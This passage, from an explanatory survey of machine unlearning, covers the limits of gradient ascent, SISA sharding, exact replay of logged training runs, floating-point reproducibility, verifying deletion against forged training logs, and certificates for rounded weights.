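where each label $y_i$ is $1$ or $-1$.

One can delete an example by removing its term, $\lambda_i y_i\nabla f(x_i;\theta)$, from the sum. A gradient-ascent step of the right size on that example does exactly this, leaving a sum over the retained examples. In a linear model, the retained examples' gradients are just the inputs and don't change, but in a ReLU network the step can switch hidden units on or off for those examples, which changes their gradients. Much of the proof deals with this change.

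The remaining $\lambda$'s also have to be nearly right for the retained data, and they are if the inputs are nearly orthogonal. With $m$ examples and $n$ hidden units, the theorem requires the inner product of any two inputs to be at most $0.01/(4mn)$, for inputs of length about 1. For 10 examples and 100 hidden units, that is 0.0000025. Two random vectors of that length in $D$ dimensions typically have an inner product of around $1/\sqrt D$, so random data would need about 160 billion dimensions, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so gradient ascent may work on less extreme data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

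Melamed and colleagues count unlearning as successful if the weights point in nearly the same direction as some approximate stationary point for the retained data. They describe this criterion as a necessary condition for successful unlearning. A linear model has only one exact solution, so meeting the criterion means coming close to the retrained model. A two-layer network can have several exact solutions, and gradient ascent may end near a different one than retraining would reach. The criterion resembles Cao and Yang's older standard, which accepted any model that retraining might have produced.

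The proof is consistent with the theorem of Yu and colleagues. It covers one step of a carefully chosen size, whereas the theorem covers many steps. The proof's assumption about the data also removes most of the dependence on history, since training on A and B in either order gives the same linear model when their inputs are at right angles. In the linear case, training until the weights approach a fixed direction removes the effect of earlier stages, while the penalty in Yu and colleagues' stages preserves it.

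Real forget sets usually overlap with the retained data. If the forget set is a random sample, the retrained model should do about as well on it as on new data. For 1,000 deleted images, *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows that the chance of the two accuracies differing by five points or more is at most 1.4%. A method that keeps lowering accuracy on the forget set therefore moves away from the retrained model.

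They also analyse logistic regression on correlated data, using a method that combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set. For forget sets of certain sizes, the method's solution and the retrained model lie on opposite sides of the original model, so the method moves away from the retrained model from the first step and no stopping time helps. In tests on CIFAR-10, they compared the predictions of 100 unlearned networks with those of 100 retrained ones to measure the distribution over seeds rather than a single pair of models. Most unlearning runs either changed the network very little or severely damaged it. Some runs seemed to forget ten random images successfully, but finding them required choosing the learning rate and stopping time after seeing the comparison with retraining.

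Two papers from 2026 link such failures to measurable overlap. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* finds that forgetting damages retained performance when the gradients of the forget and retain sets are strongly aligned, and can be stable otherwise. *Loss is Not Behavior* derives a matrix that measures how much a change aimed at the forget set also changes the outputs on retained examples. For a linear model, the owner can compute this matrix before unlearning to see which forget sets will cause problems.

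### Information that the finished model may not contain

Yu and colleagues conclude that a method can have at most two of three properties: using only gradients from the forget set, working without knowledge of the training history, and achieving retrain equivalence. They prove this only for gradient ascent on linear models. The theorem doesn't cover methods that use retained data, prepare for deletion during training or come with a certificate, so it excludes most of the convex and checkpoint methods.

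Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove a broader limit that applies to any method that receives only the trained model and the forget set, whether or not it uses gradients. They consider one model with two possible targets, where Yu and colleagues consider two different models with the same target. For example, a model that stores only the average of its training numbers stores 5 whether it was trained on 2, 4, 6 and 8 or on just 2 and 8. Deleting the 8 should give 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, but the method receives the same model and forget set in both. It can't give both answers unless the model also stores how many numbers it was trained on.

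An example can be deleted exactly from an average if the number of examples is stored, but other models need much more information. Radić and colleagues construct a case of ridge regression in which the fitted weights are always zero and so contain no information about the dataset. To support exact deletion of single examples from a dataset of 800, the model would have to store at least 158 bits about them, and this minimum grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. For support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin, they prove that no such unlearning method can guarantee any fixed $\varepsilon$ for all datasets unless it also degrades models that have nothing to delete.

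Large networks memorise a lot of their training data, so their weights may already contain the information needed for a deletion. Radić and colleagues leave open whether any method could extract it reliably.

A developer can also keep the missing information outside the model, for example by recording the training order or saving checkpoints. *Revisiting the Past* (2025), which responds directly to the findings of Yu and colleagues, presents a method called MSA that builds its unlearning update from an earlier checkpoint. The paper tests MSA by removing TOFU's fictitious authors after the model has been trained further on a large amount of ordinary web text. When MSA used a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the authors, the result was close to the ideal model despite the later training. The method did worse on several measures with a checkpoint from just after the model was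 trained on them.

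## Replaying a recorded training run without the deleted examples

An owner who has saved enough about a training run can return to a point before the forget set first appeared and repeat the rest of the training without it, rather than estimate what the run would have done. This works however unstable training is, because if the deletion would have sent the network into a different basin, the repeated run ends up in that basin too. Unlike certified rewinding, replaying leaves no error for noise to hide.

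*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. SISA splits the training data into shards, trains a separate network on each, and combines their predictions by vote. It also divides each shard into slices. Each network trains on the first slice of its shard, then on the first two together, and so on, and the owner saves the network's weights before adding each slice. After a deletion, training resumes from the weights saved just before the slice containing the deleted example was added.

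Suppose 100,000 examples are split into 20 shards of 5,000. Deleting one example means retraining one network on 4,999 examples, which takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. Slices reduce this further, but on average by a factor of at most 1.5, because the later stages train on more data and account for most of the computation. With 50 slices per shard, a single deletion takes about a thirtieth of the computation of full retraining.

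The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If the owner handles $K$ requests together, with $N$ examples in $S$ shards, the expected number of examples to retrain on is

$$N\left[1-\left(1-\frac1S\right)^K\right]-K.$$

For 60 requests in this example, that is about 95,300 of the 100,000, because nearly every shard has lost at least one example. In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 4.63 times for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records, but only 1.36 times for 39 deletions from ImageNet. They argue that real requests are much rarer, at around one per million records.

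SISA's networks are less accurate because each one trains on so little data. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on the shopping records. On ImageNet, top-five accuracy (how often the correct label is among the top five guesses) fell by 16 points on average, or by 12 when the networks' probabilities were averaged instead of their votes being counted. Starting every network from the same pre-trained weights shrank the gap considerably, to less than one point in top-five accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ten shards, but SISA can't delete the pre-training data.

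### Recording a run in enough detail to repeat it

*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) keeps a single network and records its training in a log. Language models often train in microbatches, small groups of examples whose gradients are added together before the weights change. In the August 2026 version, the log has a 32-byte record for each microbatch.

| Entry | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
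| Tag computed from the examples' identifiers | 8 | Detects a mismatch with the full list of identifiers |
| Seed | 8 | Repeats the random choices |
| Learning rate | 4 | Repeats the step size |
| Step number | 4 | Assigns the microbatch to the right step |
| Number of examples | 2 | Checks the microbatch's size |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the microbatch after which the weights change |
| Checksum | 4 | Detects a corrupted record |

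A separate file lists the identifiers of all examples in order. For a network with 2.8 billion weights, the log and the list together took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint, so checkpoints take up nearly all the storage.

The replay deletes an example by filling its slot in the microbatch with a dummy text whose loss has weight zero. All other examples keep their places, seeds and learning rates. The program checks each example's identifier before looking up its text, so the owner can erase the deleted texts from the replay's data before the replay starts.

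The loss has to be a sum over examples. If it were an average, removing one of four examples would multiply each remaining gradient by 1/3 instead of 1/4. The replay also skips any step that has lost all its examples. Otherwise AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, would still change the model's weights, because its running averages and weight decay act even when the gradient is zero.

The replay starts from the latest checkpoint before the forget set's first appearance. If the owner saves a checkpoint every 250 steps and the first deleted example appears at step 760, training resumes from step 750. The forget set hasn't influenced the weights or the optimiser's running averages saved in that checkpoint, so neither needs correction.

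Everything else about the run has to stay the same, including the software versions, the model of GPU, the number format and the routines that do the arithmetic. Abdullah X's guarantee covers only runs on a single GPU under these conditions. It doesn't apply to networks whose training nobody recorded.

### Equality to the last bit

Abdullah X tested the system by further training Pythia, a family of open language models, on Wikipedia passages, and by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU's data about fictitious authors. In each test, a reference run started from the same checkpoint, used the original data, and gave the deleted examples zero weight. The replay then ran on data that no longer contained those examples.

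The two runs matched bit for bit in every test, in both the weights and the optimiser's state. For Pythia 2.8B, all 2,775,208,960 values agreed after a random 5% of the passages were deleted. For Llama, all 1,498,482,688 agreed after 400 of the 4,000 examples were deleted. For the smallest network, Pythia 160M, the runs matched for four different deletions. Two deterministic programs with identical inputs must agree, so the tests mainly show that the system kept every input identical. The replay and the reference share most of their code, so an error in that code could affect both without causing a mismatch.

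On Pythia 160M, Abdullah X also tried two other ways of leaving out the forget set. Filtering removes the deleted passages from their microbatches and leaves those microbatches smaller. Repacking moves the remaining passages up to fill the gaps, which changes nearly every later batch. The table gives the distance between the resulting weights and the reference. The full run had 1,266 steps. The replay with zero-weight slots had a distance of exactly zero in every row.

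| Deleted passages | Checkpoint | Distance after filtering | Distance after repacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, early in the run | Step 0 | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203, in the middle | Step 250 | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203, late in the run | Step 750 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013, at random | Step 0 | 3.24 | 3.19 |

A distance of 3.2 amounts to a typical difference of about 0.00025 per weight. Deleting 20 early passages moved the weights about as far from the reference as deleting 1,013 random ones. Similarly, the size of a disturbance hardly mattered in Kwok and colleagues' fine-tuned networks. In exact arithmetic, filtering should make no difference, because the remaining gradients have the same sum. The distances must come from rounding or from random draws that depend on the microbatch size.

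All three procedures train on the same retained passages, so "the model trained without these examples" describes each of their results. The phrase identifies a single set of weights only after someone specifies the batches, the random choices and the arithmetic. After the random deletion, for example, repacking gives about 1,203 steps, while the replay keeps the original 1,266. Comparing distributions over seeds removes only part of the ambiguity, because someone still has to decide whether the retrained model's batches have gaps. Abdullah X claims only that an owner has to name the reference before claiming to match it, not that keeping the gaps is the best choice.

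Exact deletion may also hardly change a model's behaviour. The Llama model gave the deleted answers an average probability of 0.168 before the deletion and 0.167 after. It seems to have learned little from the training data in the first place, since its average for the retained answers was only 0.165, compared with 0.880 for the benchmark's own model trained on the retained data. The Pythia tests are limited in a different way, because Pythia's original training data included Wikipedia and the network had probably seen many of the deleted passages before the recorded run began.

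### Why the order of addition matters

Computers round the result of nearly every operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Training a network involves an enormous number of such sums. A GPU splits each one into parts, adds them in parallel and combines the results, and the order can depend on the hardware and batch size. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists two other causes of variation in common software: some programs automatically choose among several algorithms, and some let parallel threads add to the same number in whatever order they finish. Abdullah X's system turns off automatic selection and requires deterministic routines.

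Rounding differences are tiny, but *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that training can be extremely sensitive to them, as Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment suggests. A replay therefore has to reproduce every sum exactly.

A program that always gives the same result on one machine may give a different result on another. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) wrote arithmetic routines that give identical results on CPUs and on GPUs from different makers. The routines round in the same places and add numbers in a fixed order, which makes them somewhat slower. They compute each random number from the seed and the number's position, because different machines otherwise draw different numbers from the same seed.

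Donaghy and colleagues used these routines to train a 1.61-billion-parameter language model on many GPUs. The order of its training data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, and anyone can repeat a single step on one ordinary computer and compare the result with the published run. They built the system to let outsiders check how the model was trained and didn't test deletion. Still, their work suggests that exact replay needn't be limited to one GPU, although repeating the whole run would require a cluster.

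### How much of the run has to be repeated

Suppose a run passes once over $T$ examples, and $m$ of them, at random positions, have to go. These divide the run into $m+1$ stretches of equal average length, so the first deleted example is on average at position

$$\frac{T+1}{m+1}.$$

With 400 deletions, the first deleted example appears on average about 1/401 of the way through the run, so the owner has to repeat 99.75% of the run even with a checkpoint saved right before that point. A single deletion requires repeating half the run on average, and 20 deletions require repeating 95%.

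Fine-tuning usually goes through the data several times, so deleting even one example means repeating most of the run. On average, the example first appears halfway through the first pass, so with five passes the owner repeats 90% of the run. The Llama run had five passes, and the first of its 400 deleted examples would on average be about the tenth of the 20,000 examples the network saw, counting repeats. The replay took 1,715 seconds, compared with 1,723 for the original run. For Pythia 2.8B, the times were 3,136 and 3,183 seconds. Both replays had to start from step 0, so they amounted to retraining with the old random choices.

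Replay saves a lot of computation only if the deleted examples come late in training. Deleting late examples from Pythia 160M's run still meant repeating 41% of the steps. An owner could put the data that people are most likely to withdraw at the end, although the order of training also affects what a language model learns. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest arranging shards and slices in a similar way. They warn that people who receive unfair predictions may be more likely to ask for deletion, and that grouping their data together could make predictions less fair.

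### Proving that the deletion happened

An outsider may want proof that the owner retrained the network. Since the final weights can't provide it, Thudi and colleagues consider an owner who also hands over a log of every checkpoint and batch. The outsider can then repeat each step and check that it produces the next checkpoint, within a small tolerance for rounding.

A log without the deleted example doesn't prove that the model was trained without it either. A dishonest owner can take the genuine log of the original training and substitute other batches only at the steps that used the example. Substitutes with nearly the same average gradient are easier to find when batches are large, because the variance of a batch's average gradient is inversely proportional to the number of examples in it. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network trained on MNIST. With batches of 1,000, the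 best of many random batches reproduced the next checkpoint to within about 0.000001.

Whether such a forgery succeeds depends on how much error the verifier tolerates. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much rounding makes honest repetitions of the same step differ. Existing forgeries often had errors several orders of magnitude larger, which a careful verifier would notice. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) finds that a randomly drawn example has a vanishingly small chance of working as a forgery unless someone has engineered the data.

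If replay matches bit for bit, the verifier can set the tolerance to zero, which makes forgery even harder. But forgery is still easy if the dataset contains an exact copy of the deleted photograph, because replacing one with the other gives the same gradient. Thudi and colleagues don't restrict the order in which a log may use the data. A verifier who insists on the original order, with empty slots for the deleted examples, would catch this substitution because the copy would fill a slot that should be empty.

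The verifier must also know that the original log is genuine. Abdullah X's checksums detect accidental damage, but an owner can replace both a file and its checksum without being detected. Thudi and colleagues suggest controls on where the data came from and verifiable computation, which proves what data a calculation used.

### Certificates for rounded weights

An honest owner can also release the wrong weights, because most certificates assume exact arithmetic, while the released weights are computed with rounding. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, check the actual weights just before release. They mainly study the kind of final layer that Quan and colleagues used, where an owner deletes an example by subtracting its terms from stored sums.

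Each deletion adds rounding errors to those sums. In the averaging example, the retained numbers 2, 4 and 6 give the equation $3w=12$, so $w=4$. If rounding has turned the stored 12 into 11.97, solving the stored equation exactly gives $w=3.99$ instead of 4. Zhao and colleagues therefore keep and update an upper bound on how far the stored sums may have drifted from the true ones.

They then use this limit to bound the error in the weights. Let $H\theta'=B$ be the true equation for the retrained weights $\theta'$, $\theta$ the weights awaiting release, and $P$ an approximate inverse of $H$. If $\|I-PH\|\le\kappa<1$ and $\|P(B-H\theta)\|\le\rho$, then

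$$\|\theta-\theta'\|\le\frac{\rho}{1-\kappa}.$$

Setting $H=3$, $B=12$, $\theta=3.99$ and $P=0.33$ gives $\kappa=0.01$, $\rho=0.0099$ and a bound of 0.01, which is exactly the error. In practice the bound is looser, because the program has to allow for the largest possible drift in $H$ and $B$.

In a stress test, Zhao and colleagues produced 9,000 sets of weights from sums stored in single precision, and 1,703 of them missed a tolerance of 0.1%. All 1,703 passed a check that used only the stored equation. The new check rejected them all, but at first it also rejected about a third of the sets that met the tolerance. With the sums stored in double precision, all 9,000 sets met the tolerance and passed.

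They also applied their approach to Guo and colleagues' certified removal, which retrains when its running total of errors reaches a limit. Accounting for rounding made retraining happen at most four deletions sooner, in runs that had previously allowed between 232 and 277 deletions. Rounding had little effect there, but the number format alone can make a tolerance impossible to meet. For one final layer, no weights in the 16-bit format BF16 could come within 0.1% of the retrained ones, though weights in FP16, another 16-bit format, could. Rounding to BF16 can change a number by up to about 0.4%, compared with 0.05% for FP16.

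This kind of certificate requires a loss with a single minimum, so it covers final layers but not whole deep networks. In a deep network, rounding can change where training ends, so a reference computed in exact arithmetic may be far from anything a real run would produce. Abdullah X's replays used BF16 throughout and still had no error, because the reference was another BF16 run that rounded every number the same way.
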